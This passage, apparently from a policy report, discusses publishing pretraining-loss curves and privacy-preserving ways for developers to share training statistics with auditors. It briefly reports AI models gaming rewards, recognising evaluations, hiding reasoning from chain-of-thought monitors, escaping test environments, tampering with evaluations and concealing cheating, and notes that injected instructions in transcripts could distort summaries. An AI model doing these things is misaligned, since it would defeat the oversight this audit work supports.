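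At the faster rate, a developer with a model at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in just under five months and 0.68 in about six. At the older rate, reaching those values would take between two and a half and four years. How soon a developer would reach a limit in that range therefore depends heavily on whether the faster rate lasts, and the second line covers only about nine months.

The first line also combines a period of quick progress with a later one in which progress nearly stopped. From 2022 to the break, it falls by roughly 0.08, about as much as in the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, which took a year at most. Progress in 2026 is at most about twice as fast as in that step.

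Other readers were more struck by how little pretraining loss changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was an exception, at 0.876. Users noticed the models improving, so most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 must have come from reinforcement learning and other stages after pretraining.

This fits press reports from the time. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, written in late 2024, recounts reports by Bloomberg and The Information that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all disappointed with recent large runs. It also cites a conflicting account from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had successfully trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and kept it in-house to generate training data for a smaller one. A loss curve that covers only released models would omit such a run, so an auditor would need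 to ask which models the developer had left out.

The cause of the break is disputed. If compute grows at a steady rate, a scaling law predicts that the loss will fall more and more slowly. A steeper fall therefore means compute grew faster, methods improved, or both, and the losses alone don't show which. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that METR should have considered a mundane explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated human research all at once, and used computing power it already had for a quick series of larger runs. In support, gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together.

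OpenAI's explanation is similar. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. If gw is right, much of the steep fall is catching up, and extending METR's second line far into the future would be a mistake. OpenAI withheld the compute figures for each model, which would help settle the matter.

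### When two developers' losses are comparable

Two losses are directly comparable only if the developers measured them on the same text, split into the same tokens. Microsoft met both conditions by running its MAI-2 Base model, which splits text with OpenAI's tokenizer, on OpenAI's test set with OpenAI's permission. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the result, called the access a special case and suggested that developers with different tokenizers may have to report bits per byte instead.

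The problem is that a loss per token depends on how much text a token holds. A tokenizer with longer tokens gives the model fewer predictions to make, but each one is harder. Bits per byte removes this effect by dividing the error by the amount of underlying text:

bits per byte = L / (b · ln 2)

Here L is the loss per token in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, and b is the average number of bytes per token in the test text. A byte holds one ordinary letter or symbol. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits.

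Suppose model A has a loss of 0.9 nats with 4.0 bytes per token, and model B has a loss of 0.8 nats with 3.5 bytes per token. B looks better by a wide margin, but the conversion reverses the order:

A: 0.9 / (4.0 × 0.693) ≈ 0.325 bits per byte

B: 0.8 / (3.5 × 0.693) ≈ 0.330 bits per byte

A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it. A file of one million bytes contains 250,000 of A's tokens and about 286,000 of B's. A program could compress the file to about 40,600 bytes using A's predictions and about 41,200 using B's. A is therefore the better model of this text, although its loss per token is higher.

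Converting to bits per byte would not make Manacá-1B's final loss of 2.07 on Portuguese comparable with GPT-3.5's 0.99 on code, because one text is harder to predict than the other. Developers could use a common test set, but it would have to stay out of all their training data, which is difficult once it is public. If one company keeps the set private, the others need its permission to use it, and their models may be at a disadvantage on code written in that company's style.

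Loss also depends on the test conditions. A model predicts the end of a long file better when it has the beginning as context, so its loss will be lower on whole files than on short extracts. Developers would have to agree on details like this before an outsider could rank their models, but each could track its own models over time without such an agreement.

### Doubts about the measurement

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raised the concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of the measurement. The test code could cause this. It is a fixed snapshot, but each new model trains on more recent material, probably including more code written by AI. The snapshot might therefore resemble later models' training data more closely, lowering their loss without any general improvement. Microsoft's model reached a similar loss, which is some evidence against an explanation specific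 to OpenAI but does not rule out a trend in training data that both companies share.

OpenAI also describes its held-out set as small, so small differences between models may be due to chance. Suppose the errors on single tokens are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 nats. The standard error of the average would then be 0.002 nats over a million tokens and 0.02 over 10,000. Errors on neighbouring tokens are correlated, which makes the real uncertainty larger. But every model is tested on the same text, so part of the chance error cancels when readers compare two models. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the fall from 0.91 to below 0.8, but it could easily explain the gap of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3. The set is also narrow because it comes from one company, and a larger sample of the same code would not fix that.

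OpenAI moved from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to one of about 200,000 in GPT-4o, and critics worry that the plot does not correct for this change of tokenizer. If the new tokens held 3% more text on average, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be about 0.94 with the new tokenizer, and the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would be 0.033 rather than 0.006. The flat stretch may therefore understate progress at its start. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't by itself explain a break in February 2026.

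### Pressure on Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's release immediately raised the question of why other developers had not done the same. Cotra hoped that other companies would follow, since perplexity is a natural quantity to track and set limits on. Others appealed to Anthropic and Google by name. They argued that even figures outsiders can compare only within a developer's own model family would be a useful start.

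Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, suspected that the unredacted version of METR's assessment of Anthropic already contained an equivalent series, though he had no inside information. He also argued that such numbers can't be very sensitive commercially, because OpenAI chose to publish its own. But OpenAI said that the plot does help competitors, so its decision shows only that one company was willing to give them that help. A company whose advantage lies more in pretraining could lose more.

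Anthropic also had a legal reason to be careful. It had just sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December, during which a company limits what it says to investors. American securities law makes a company liable for important omissions from its offering documents, so publishing a striking new number could lead shareholders to ask why those documents had left it out.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's pretraining loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Like OpenAI's, it falls over time. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes but not the levels. It adds that Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others. Google had been part of the same appeals, but the discussion in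 early December focused on figures from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. Because this is an upper bound for a group of models, a regulator can learn roughly how large the runs were, but a rival can't work out the size of any particular model.

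### Why a limit on loss could miss the strongest model

Kaplan regards loss as an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it alone as a limit. His main evidence compares losses with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. IT之家 reports these figures for four OpenAI models:

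| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable by 12 points. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3 and reaches a similar conclusion, that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

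Pachocki had already acknowledged that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its perplexity, which is why he proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". The remaining disagreement is about how much to rely on loss. If later training only draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining, loss still gives some indication of how capable the model could eventually become. The table doesn't refute that, because nobody knows how well GPT-4.5 would have scored with as much reinforcement learning as o3. But a regulator judging the model that a company is about to use would need the second column.

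Kaplan's other objections concern how developers would respond to a limit. They could change the number by organising training or formatting the test differently. This is an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers potentially more dangerous because badly designed rewards can directly teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Lorica notes that Anthropic is also concerned that developers could spend a pause in pretraining finding better methods for the next run.

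Kaplan cites Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, where lower is better, as evidence that larger pretrained models need not behave worse. The scores fall as the models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He acknowledges that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated, so a better score may partly reflect better recognition of the test.

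Kaplan wants several measures instead of a single threshold: benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and figures on how much AI is speeding up research. He also proposes outside auditors who work inside the company, and a delay before a developer uses a new frontier model internally to build its successor. He accepts part of Pachocki's concern about monitoring. Stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its chain of thought when told to. But he expects that separate monitoring models can still help catch specific misconduct, such as escaping from a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if developers strengthen them in step with the models they monitor.

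## How averaging and noise protect the records behind a figure

A reader of OpenAI's loss curve learns almost nothing about any one line of the company's test code, because each loss is an average over many tokens. Most aggregate statistics protect the records behind them in this way. The protection can fail if the group is small, if one member supplies most of the total, or if readers can subtract one published figure from another. Adding random noise makes the protection measurable, but the amount needed to hide a single record is far too small to conceal what the figure reveals about a company's data as a whole.

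### What a single loss gives away

Training usually lowers a model's loss more on its training text than on similar text outside the training set. If a model has a loss of 1.2 on one newspaper article and about 2.3 on comparable articles published after the developer collected its data, the first article was probably in the training set. Researchers call this test membership inference, and *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) cites several such attacks on language models. The signal is weaker if the article appeared only once in a long training run, but a log of the loss on every document would still let anyone who obtained it try the test on all of them. A publisher might use it to find its own articles, and a stranger might use it to find a patient's medical notes.

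Averaging over many examples removes nearly all of this signal. If the article is one of a million examples, swapping it for an ordinary one changes the average by about 1.1 millionths, which disappears when the developer rounds to two decimal places. If it is one of ten, the swap changes the average by 0.11, and a reader who knows the other nine losses can calculate the tenth exactly.

### Subtracting one figure from another

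Two averages that are each safe can reveal a third that the developer never published. Suppose a developer reports that the mean loss over the first 1,000 steps was 2.00 and that the mean over the first 1,100 steps was 1.99. Multiplying each mean by its number of steps and subtracting gives the mean for the last 100:

(1,100 × 1.99 − 1,000 × 2.00) / 100 = 1.89

This is a differencing attack. If those 100 steps used one supplier's archive, a rival learns how well the model predicts that archive. Rounding offers some defence. If both published means are rounded, the true mean for the last 100 steps could be anywhere from about 1.79 to 2.00. With one decimal place, both means would be 2.0 and the subtraction would be useless. But a developer that reports more often, or with more digits, loses this protection.

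Statistical offices have dealt with the same problem in business tables for decades. *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide to protecting such tables, gives the example of a sector with three subsectors that produces 56,600 million euros' worth of goods. The office publishes 47,600 and 8,002 for two of the subsectors and withholds the third, but anyone can find by subtraction that it is 998. A developer would make the same mistake if it published its total token count and the size of every data source except one.

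The usual remedy is to withhold another subsector, so that subtraction gives only the sum of the two. In larger tables, readers can still narrow the range of possible values for a hidden cell. Suppose four hidden cells form a square with row totals of 7 and 3 and column totals of 6 and 4. The top-left cell can be at most 6, its column total. The cell below it can be at most 3, its row total, so the top-left cell must be at least 3 to bring the column to 6. An office therefore has to check what range readers could calculate for each hidden value, as well as whether they could calculate it exactly.

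Percentages can leak information in the same way. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium. A reader can work out that the remaining conversation shows high frustration, even if the company has suppressed that category for being too small.

### Differential privacy

Rounding and withholding depend on guesses about what readers already know. Differential privacy avoids those guesses by limiting how much any one record can affect the published result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, define it for a randomised procedure M and two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record. For every possible set of results S,

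Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy parameter ε limits how much more likely a result can become when a particular record is included, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The parameter δ allows a small probability that this limit fails, and it is zero in many procedures.

For a count, the standard procedure is the Laplace mechanism. It adds a random number z drawn from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero:

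p(z) = (1 / 2b) · e^(−|z| / b), with b = Δ / ε

Here Δ is the most that one protected unit could change the count, and b is the scale of the noise, which equals its average size. Moving the true count by Δ changes the probability of any published value by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which is e^ε, so the guarantee holds. Liu and colleagues use a version that adds whole-number noise.

Suppose a monitor flags 1,240 of 100,000 reinforcement learning episodes for cheating, and the developer wants to protect each episode with ε = 0.5. One episode can change the count by at most 1, so the scale of the noise is 1 / 0.5 = 2. In 95% of cases the published count will be within about 6 of the true count, and the rate will still round to 1.2%. If the 100,000 episodes are a random sample from a longer run, sampling error matters more than the noise, since it typically moves the count by about 35.

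With this ε, including a particular episode in the data can make any published count at most about 1.65 times as likely. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the episode was in the data could become at most 62% sure. The noise does not hide the rate of cheating, which the auditor wants to know. A developer that considers the rate sensitive would need another method, such as publishing a band.

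### Choosing what to protect

The guarantee covers only the unit the developer chose. Suppose one supplier contributed 5,000 of the 100,000 episodes and wants to conceal whether the developer used its tasks. Removing the supplier could change the count by as much as 5,000, so the noise scale must be 5,000 / 0.5 = 10,000. The average error would then be about eight times the true count of 1,240, making the figure useless.

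A developer can reduce the noise by limiting how much each supplier contributes to the statistic. If the 100,000 episodes came from 2,000 suppliers with 50 each, protecting a supplier would require noise of scale 100, or about 8% of the count of flagged episodes. With 20 suppliers, no such limit helps much. Taking only 50 episodes from each would leave a sample of 1,000 with about 12 flagged episodes, and the noise would still have scale 100. Noise can hide a supplier only if there are many suppliers and none is very large.

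Claims of differential privacy are easy to misread. NIST considers the technique relatively mature but says that a lack of standards makes it harder to use well. The agency published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations assess vendors' claims. An auditor told that a training statistic is differentially private should ask for the value of ε, the protected unit and the number of releases the guarantee covers.

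### Ninety daily releases

Privacy parameters add up when the same record affects several releases. Liu and colleagues use this rule to prove their system's privacy guarantee. The system has separate privacy parameters for grouping conversations, counting them and choosing keywords.

If the developer publishes a running total of flagged episodes every day for 90 days, each time with fresh noise and ε = 0.5, an episode from the first day affects all 90 totals. The combined parameter is then 90 × 0.5 = 45. The limit on how much the episode can affect the probability of a result rises from a factor of 1.65 to about 3 × 10¹⁹, which is no protection in practice. More careful accounting, using the conversion formula in *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), lowers the combined parameter only to about 33, with δ at one in 100,000.

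If the true total stayed at 1,240 throughout, a reader could average the 90 noisy versions and reduce the typical error from about 2.8 to 0.3. Rounding the average would then give the exact count about nine times in ten.

To keep the combined parameter at 0.5, the developer would have to raise the noise scale on each total from 2 to 180. Publishing only the number of new episodes each day would work better. Each episode then affects only one count, so its combined parameter stays at 0.5 however long the series runs. A supplier whose tasks appear every day would still lose protection with each release.

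### Adding up figures from several companies

A regulator might want to publish only a total for the whole industry, as Chan and colleagues suggested for how developers divide their computing power. In the examples that follow, companies A, B, C and D report 60, 35, 3 and 2 units, for a total of 100.

Someone must add up the companies' figures, and a government statistics office can do this if the companies trust it with their data. A private intermediary is harder to find, according to OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, because an organisation that knows an industry well enough to protect its data often works in that industry and has a conflict of interest. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, proposes a hardware enclave or a cryptographic protocol instead.

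Secure aggregation is a protocol for adding up companies' figures without revealing each one. Each pair of companies agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. If A and B agree on 412, A's 60 becomes 472 and B's 35 becomes −377, but the two still add up to 95. Once every pair has done this, each company sends in its altered figure. The random numbers cancel when the figures are added, leaving the true total. In practice, the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, so that the altered figures look completely random.

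If a company drops out of the protocol before sending its figure, its random numbers no longer cancel, and the others need a way to remove them. A company can also enter a false figure, which makes the total wrong without anyone noticing. Bluemke and colleagues distinguish input privacy, which lets people compute with data they cannot read, from output privacy, which limits what they can infer from the result. Secure aggregation provides only input privacy, so company B never sees A's figure but can still learn a lot from the total.

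### When a total exposes its largest member

Company B knows that it contributed 35 of the 100, so the other three contributed 65. If B also knows that A is much larger than C and D, it can estimate A's figure as slightly below 65. The true figure is 60, so even an estimate of 65 would be only 8.3% too high.

Statistical offices use several rules to catch such cases. The simplest requires a minimum number of contributors, usually three. Under an (n, k) dominance rule, an office withholds the total if the n largest contributions make up more than k% of it. Under the p% rule, it withholds the total X if

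X − x₁ − x₂ < (p / 100) · x₁

where x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions. The left side is the error that the second-largest company would make by subtracting its own share and attributing everything else to the largest. The rules disagree about the four companies:

| Rule | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| At least three contributors | 4 contributors | Publish |
| Dominance, n = 1 and k = 90 | 60 is not more than 90 | Publish |
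| Dominance, n = 2 and k = 90 | 60 + 35 = 95, more than 90 | Withhold |
| p% rule, p = 10 | 100 − 60 − 35 = 5, less than 6 | Withhold |

A rule that limits only the largest company's share can still let the second largest estimate the largest's figure closely. *Magnitude tabular data* describes a total of 100,000 with leading contributions of 50,000 and 49,000. The total passes the rule with n = 1, but the company with 49,000 can estimate its rival's figure to within 2%. *Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (1994) records a stricter limit at the Economic Research Service, a US agency, which required at least three observations and, without written permission, no respondent with 60% or more of the total. Company A, at exactly 60%, would fail. If A had 59 and B had 36, the total would pass, and B's estimate of A's figure would be only 8.5% too high.

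The guide recommends the p% rule over dominance rules and says offices must keep the value of p secret. A competitor that knew p would be able to narrow its estimate of the largest company's figure, because it would know from publication that the smaller companies' combined share was at least p% of that figure.

Prior knowledge makes the problem worse. If B can already estimate the combined share of C and D, which is 5, to within 50%, it can estimate A's figure to within 2.5 units, or about 4%. An extension of the p% rule accounts for this. With p = 10, the smaller companies would need at least 12 units between them before the office could publish. Such knowledge is plausible in AI, because outsiders already estimate developers' computing power from chips, energy and leaks.

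### Can a handful of developers publish a safe total?

A total from only a few companies can easily pass the p% rule. If five developers contributed 20 units each, a developer that subtracted its own 20 would still have 80 to divide among four rivals. But if everyone knows that the five are about the same size, dividing the total by five reveals each figure, and none of the rules accounts for this.

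Consent can also make a total publishable. If A agrees to disclosure, the office only has to protect the other companies. A could subtract its own 60 from the total and estimate that B's figure is at most 40. B's actual figure is 35, so the estimate is 14% too high, which is acceptable with p = 10. Developers that already publish their own figures would make an industry total easier to approve, but their rivals' figures would become somewhat easier to estimate.

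Publishing repeated totals makes the differencing attack possible again. If a sixth developer joins the scheme and the total rises from 100 to 130, readers can attribute much of the increase to the newcomer. An office also has to count subsidiaries of one company as a single contributor, because three reporting units may belong to only two competitors.

Differential privacy doesn't easily solve this problem, because hiding whether A contributed at all would require noise of scale at least 60 / 0.5 = 120, which is larger than the total. An industry with a few leading developers can probably publish safe yearly totals for quantities that are spread fairly evenly among companies, such as the number of reported incidents, but probably not for the computing power of the largest training runs, where one or two companies may account for most of the total.

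### Summarising private text with a model

Totals and averages can only be computed from numbers, but much of what an auditor wants to know about reinforcement learning is in transcripts. The most developed method for summarising private text was developed to analyse chatbot conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to do this, now called Anthropic Insights.

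A model first reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done, while leaving out private details. A program groups similar answers and drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Another model writes a title and short description for each remaining group from a sample of the answers. Finally, a model reads the descriptions and removes any that contain private information. People see only the descriptions and the size of each group.

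Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final groups from 5,000 conversations. On about 19,000 invented conversations with known topics, the system recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. To protect privacy, they rely on several imperfect layers of protection, all of which would have to fail for private information to get out. They did not offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy, because differential privacy is difficult to apply to detailed descriptions in ordinary language.

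Outside teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR used the system for Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Each team designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and received only the summaries. Anthropic could review the results for privacy risks, its own confidential information, inaccuracies and details that would help people misuse Claude. It altered or removed fewer than 5% of the groups in each study's results, mostly because they described how users got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why.

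Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the summaries. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), they could not identify anyone. But they linked one group to a popular open-source software project, because many unrelated users had the same tool and its distinctive wording carried over into the group's description. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

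### How much the summaries leak

A summary of many conversations can still reveal private details if the model quotes examples from them. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the summaries quoted examples, planted strings appeared in 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. None appeared after Mehta required at least 25 conversations per group and automatically deleted text that looked like an identifier, though the number of published groups also fell from 54 to 32. The deletion program searched for the same patterns Mehta had used to make the planted strings, so the result provides little evidence about secrets in an unexpected format.

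Annamalai and colleagues tested a stronger adversary, who adds their own conversations to the data to draw out someone else's. They ran a local copy of Clio on 1,000 real conversations and, one at a time, 100 invented medical ones. When the copy used Claude models, attackers who knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom identified the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% when guessing without Clio's summaries. When they answered only if a summary seemed to contain the disease, they answered in 17% of cases and were always right.

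Larger datasets made the attack less successful but did not stop it. With 100,000 conversations, attackers who knew five symptoms could still extract the disease in 2% of cases. In a separate test, they recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100 coding conversations, although the users in these invented conversations had asked for the key to appear exactly as written. Across four families of models, Clio's final check flagged none of the 163 summaries that had exposed a disease, and it gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score.

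Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It argues that the attacker would not know the researchers' question or the sample's dates, and that the planted conversations would have to be selected at random from a very large number. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could have this information, and that malicious groups already operate large numbers of accounts. The Imperial College audit doesn't settle the dispute, because its specialists worked only from the published summaries.

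Systems with a formal privacy guarantee protect records better. Urania chooses keywords from a fixed list, adds noise to their counts, and has a model write each summary from the most common keywords without seeing the conversations. Against Urania with ε = 25, a very weak privacy setting, the attackers' answers were right 48% of the time with Claude models, compared with 100% against the copy of Clio. This protection makes the summaries less useful, because Urania covers fewer topics and the noise can put a keyword into a summary when no conversation in the group mentions it.

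### Applying the method to training transcripts

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows that the method can handle material similar to training transcripts. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The automatic labels matched independent records well, with code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that a model labelled as writing or changing code. A model could also infer the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions from file names, documents and vocabulary, which shows how much an agent's transcript reveals about its source.

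In a training run, similar clues could identify the supplier of a task. Minimum group sizes would offer less protection, because a model may attempt one task thousands of times. A group of 5,000 transcripts could all come from one supplier's task, and a description of the group would then reveal the task, which the developer wants to keep secret. The developer would need to require a minimum number of different tasks and suppliers in each group. The open-source project that the Imperial College specialists recognised suggests that even this may not be enough if many tasks share the same software.

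The adversary would also be different. Outsiders can't easily add conversations to a training run, but the transcripts may contain outside web pages and files, and the model in training writes much of the text. Instructions hidden in any of this could distort the summary. If a model had learned to conceal cheating, its transcripts might mislead the summarising model too, so an auditor would want to compare some summaries with the original transcripts.

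Minimum sizes would remove some of the events that matter most to an auditor. A minimum of 50 would exclude a type of misconduct that appears in only 30 episodes. Methods with formal guarantees have the same problem when they derive categories from the data. Chen and colleagues keep a new category only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold. Their formula puts the threshold at about 44 when the noise has a standard deviation of 10 and δ is one in 100,000. They partly compensate by having a model propose likely categories from general knowledge, but their system still has trouble with long conversations that keep changing topic, as an agent's transcript may.

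Group sizes are also a poor measure of how often something happens. Anthropic warns that two analyses of the same conversations will produce different groups. Asking for a problem in every conversation will also produce one for every conversation. To measure frequency, the company recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories.

Fixed categories also make rare events easier to report. If the developer and the auditor agree on the list before anyone looks at the data, the categories on it reveal nothing about the run, so they need no minimum. The developer can publish the 30 episodes as a count with noise of scale 2, which will usually give a result between 24 and 36. A fixed list can't reveal misconduct of a kind nobody anticipated. To find that, an auditor would need to see the small groups, and probably some of the transcripts, under a duty of confidentiality.

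## Hiding the totals themselves

Random noise can hide a single record, but it leaves the total readable. It therefore doesn't help a developer who wants to hide the total itself, such as the number of training tokens, the share of code in the data, or the compute used for each stage.

Even a bare total can help a rival by giving it a target. *Obfuscatory obscanturism*, a paper by Reiss, Wilkes and Hellerstein on how Google prepared records of a computing cluster for release, gives an example from a standard sorting test. Google published a time of 68 seconds, and a year later Yahoo's engineers had roughly equalled it. The figure showed that the goal was practical, even though it contained no instructions for reaching it.

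### Recovering a total from the finished model

Leaving a total out of a report doesn't always keep it secret, because a model's behaviour reflects the make-up of its training data. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, describe attacks that exploit this as a game. Two versions of a dataset are possible, for example one in which 80% of the emails are negative in tone and one in which 50% are. The trainer picks a version at random, trains a model on a sample from it and hands over the model. The attacker then guesses which version the trainer used. The attacker's advantage is

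|Pr[guess A | truth A] − Pr[guess A | truth B]|

It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right.

Telling 50% from 52% is much harder than telling 10% from 90%, so Suri and Evans also calculate how many training records an attacker would have to see to do equally well. If the attack estimates a share α with an average squared error of ω, the number is

n = α(1 − α) / ω

Against a model that estimates age from hand X-rays, the attack estimated the share of female patients about as well as someone who had seen 269 of the records. If the true share were one half, the typical error would be about 3 percentage points. Against a model that predicts income from census data, the attack did only as well as someone who had seen about nine records, which corresponds to an error of 17 points. The paper's most compute-intensive attack required 800 practice models for each version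 of the data, which would take too much compute for anyone to do for a frontier pretraining run.

Fine-tuned language models are easier targets. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, fine-tuned models on conversations between patients and doctors. They gave each model a patient's opening line many times and counted how many of the invented patients were women. This count was highly effective at estimating the share of women in the training data when the model had learned to write both sides of the conversation. The same method could expose a business secret of a customer that supplies its own records for fine-tuning.

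A later paper, *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), proposes a defence in which the developer trains the finished model a little further, until the share of its output with a given property matches a decoy such as a public average. This works without the original data, but only for properties the developer thought to disguise. It would also mislead an auditor who sampled the model's output to check a declared data mixture.

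Developers can even give away their data mixture through the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. To build one, a program takes a sample of text and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces. Many developers publish the ordered list of joins, even for closed models, so that customers can estimate their costs. In GPT-4o's list, the 52nd join is a semicolon followed by a line break, which is a sign of plenty of code. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turn each join into a set of inequalities. If the program joined pair m at some step, then for every other pair p

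Σ αᵢ · cᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢ · cᵢ(p)

Here αᵢ is the unknown share of category i in the sample, and cᵢ counts how often a pair occurs in typical text of that category. Thousands of joins together narrow the shares to a small range. In tests on known mixtures, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for five languages and just over one point for five kinds of source, such as books and code. Hayase and colleagues estimate that 63% of the sample behind GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code and that 39% of GPT-4o's was in languages other than English. A developer may train the model itself on a different mixture, so these figures are only a guide to the pretraining data.

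### Defining secrecy for a whole dataset

Kifer and Machanavajjhala's Pufferfish framework extends differential privacy to secrets of this kind. The data holder lists the facts to hide, the pairs of facts that readers should not be able to tell apart, and the ways the data could plausibly have arisen. One pair might be "20% of the data is code" and "40% of the data is code". The guarantee limits how much more likely any published result can be under one fact than under the other. This flexibility makes the framework hard to use, and *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) notes that working methods are difficult to derive from it.

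Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020), in *Attribute Privacy*, apply Pufferfish to properties of a whole dataset. They separate two cases. A hospital may want to hide how many of its own patients have a disease, even if everyone knows how common the disease is. A company may want to hide the make-up of the population it targets, because this would reveal its marketing strategy. For the hospital's case, they add random noise with a variance of

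σ² = (cΔ / ε)² − V, with c = √(2 ln(1.25 / δ))

Δ is the most the secret could change the expected value of the published figure. V is the variance the figure would still have if the secret stayed the same. If the formula gives zero or less, the holder can publish the exact figure.

Suppose a developer wants to publish its final loss but hide whether 20% or 40% of the data was code, and that this difference typically changes the loss by 0.05. With ε = 1 and δ at one in 100,000, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.24, ignoring V. This is about as large as the improvement in OpenAI's published losses, from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76. A count of cooling failures would need no noise, because it doesn't depend on how much of the data was code. A statistic can't be informative without leaking something. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) similarly finds that any minimally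 useful advertising system reveals something new about its audiences.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing*, set a more modest goal, which they call summary statistic privacy. They don't try to make two values of a secret indistinguishable. They measure how often the best possible attacker could guess the secret to within a chosen tolerance t:

Π = max over ĝ of Pr(|ĝ(θ′) − g(θ)| ≤ t)

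Here θ describes the true data and g(θ) is the secret figure. The holder releases θ′, and ĝ is the attacker's method of guessing the secret from it. A lower Π means better protection. The drawback is distortion, the largest possible distance between the true and released data.

Their method uses bands and needs no random noise. To hide an average, the holder divides the range of plausible averages into bands of width s and finds the band that contains the true one. The holder then adds the same amount to every value in the data, so that the average moves to the middle of its band. If the attacker considers every average in the range equally likely,

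Π ≤ 2t / s, and distortion = s / 2

Suppose the developer of the example run wants to release the duration of all 300,000 training steps, so that researchers can study slowdowns, but hide the average of 19.9 seconds. Outsiders think the average lies somewhere between 12 and 32 seconds. The developer divides that range into four-second bands. The true average falls in the band from 16 to 20, so the developer subtracts 1.9 seconds from every duration to move the average to the band's midpoint, 18. The release raises a rival's chance of guessing the true average to within half a second from one in twenty to at most one in four. The differences between steps remain exact.

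Lin and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. Limiting the rival's chance to one in four requires a distortion of more than 1.5 seconds, and the bands cause a distortion of two seconds. But the proof assumes that the rival has no other information. A rival who knows that the run took 69 days and 300,000 steps can divide to get 19.9 seconds per step.

They also tested the method on real data. On page views for 117,277 Wikipedia pages, where the secret was the average, the bands gave the best trade-off theoretically possible. Methods that add noise to each value, including one from Zhang and colleagues, did worse because the noise largely cancels in the average. On American broadband traffic, where the secret was the 95th percentile, the bands usually did best again, although a few random draws of noise did better by chance. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the other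 methods have different goals.

Developers would find the method harder to use for a series of training runs because it covers one secret at a time and Lin and colleagues give no simple limit on what an attacker could learn from repeated releases.

### Bands, growth rates and indices

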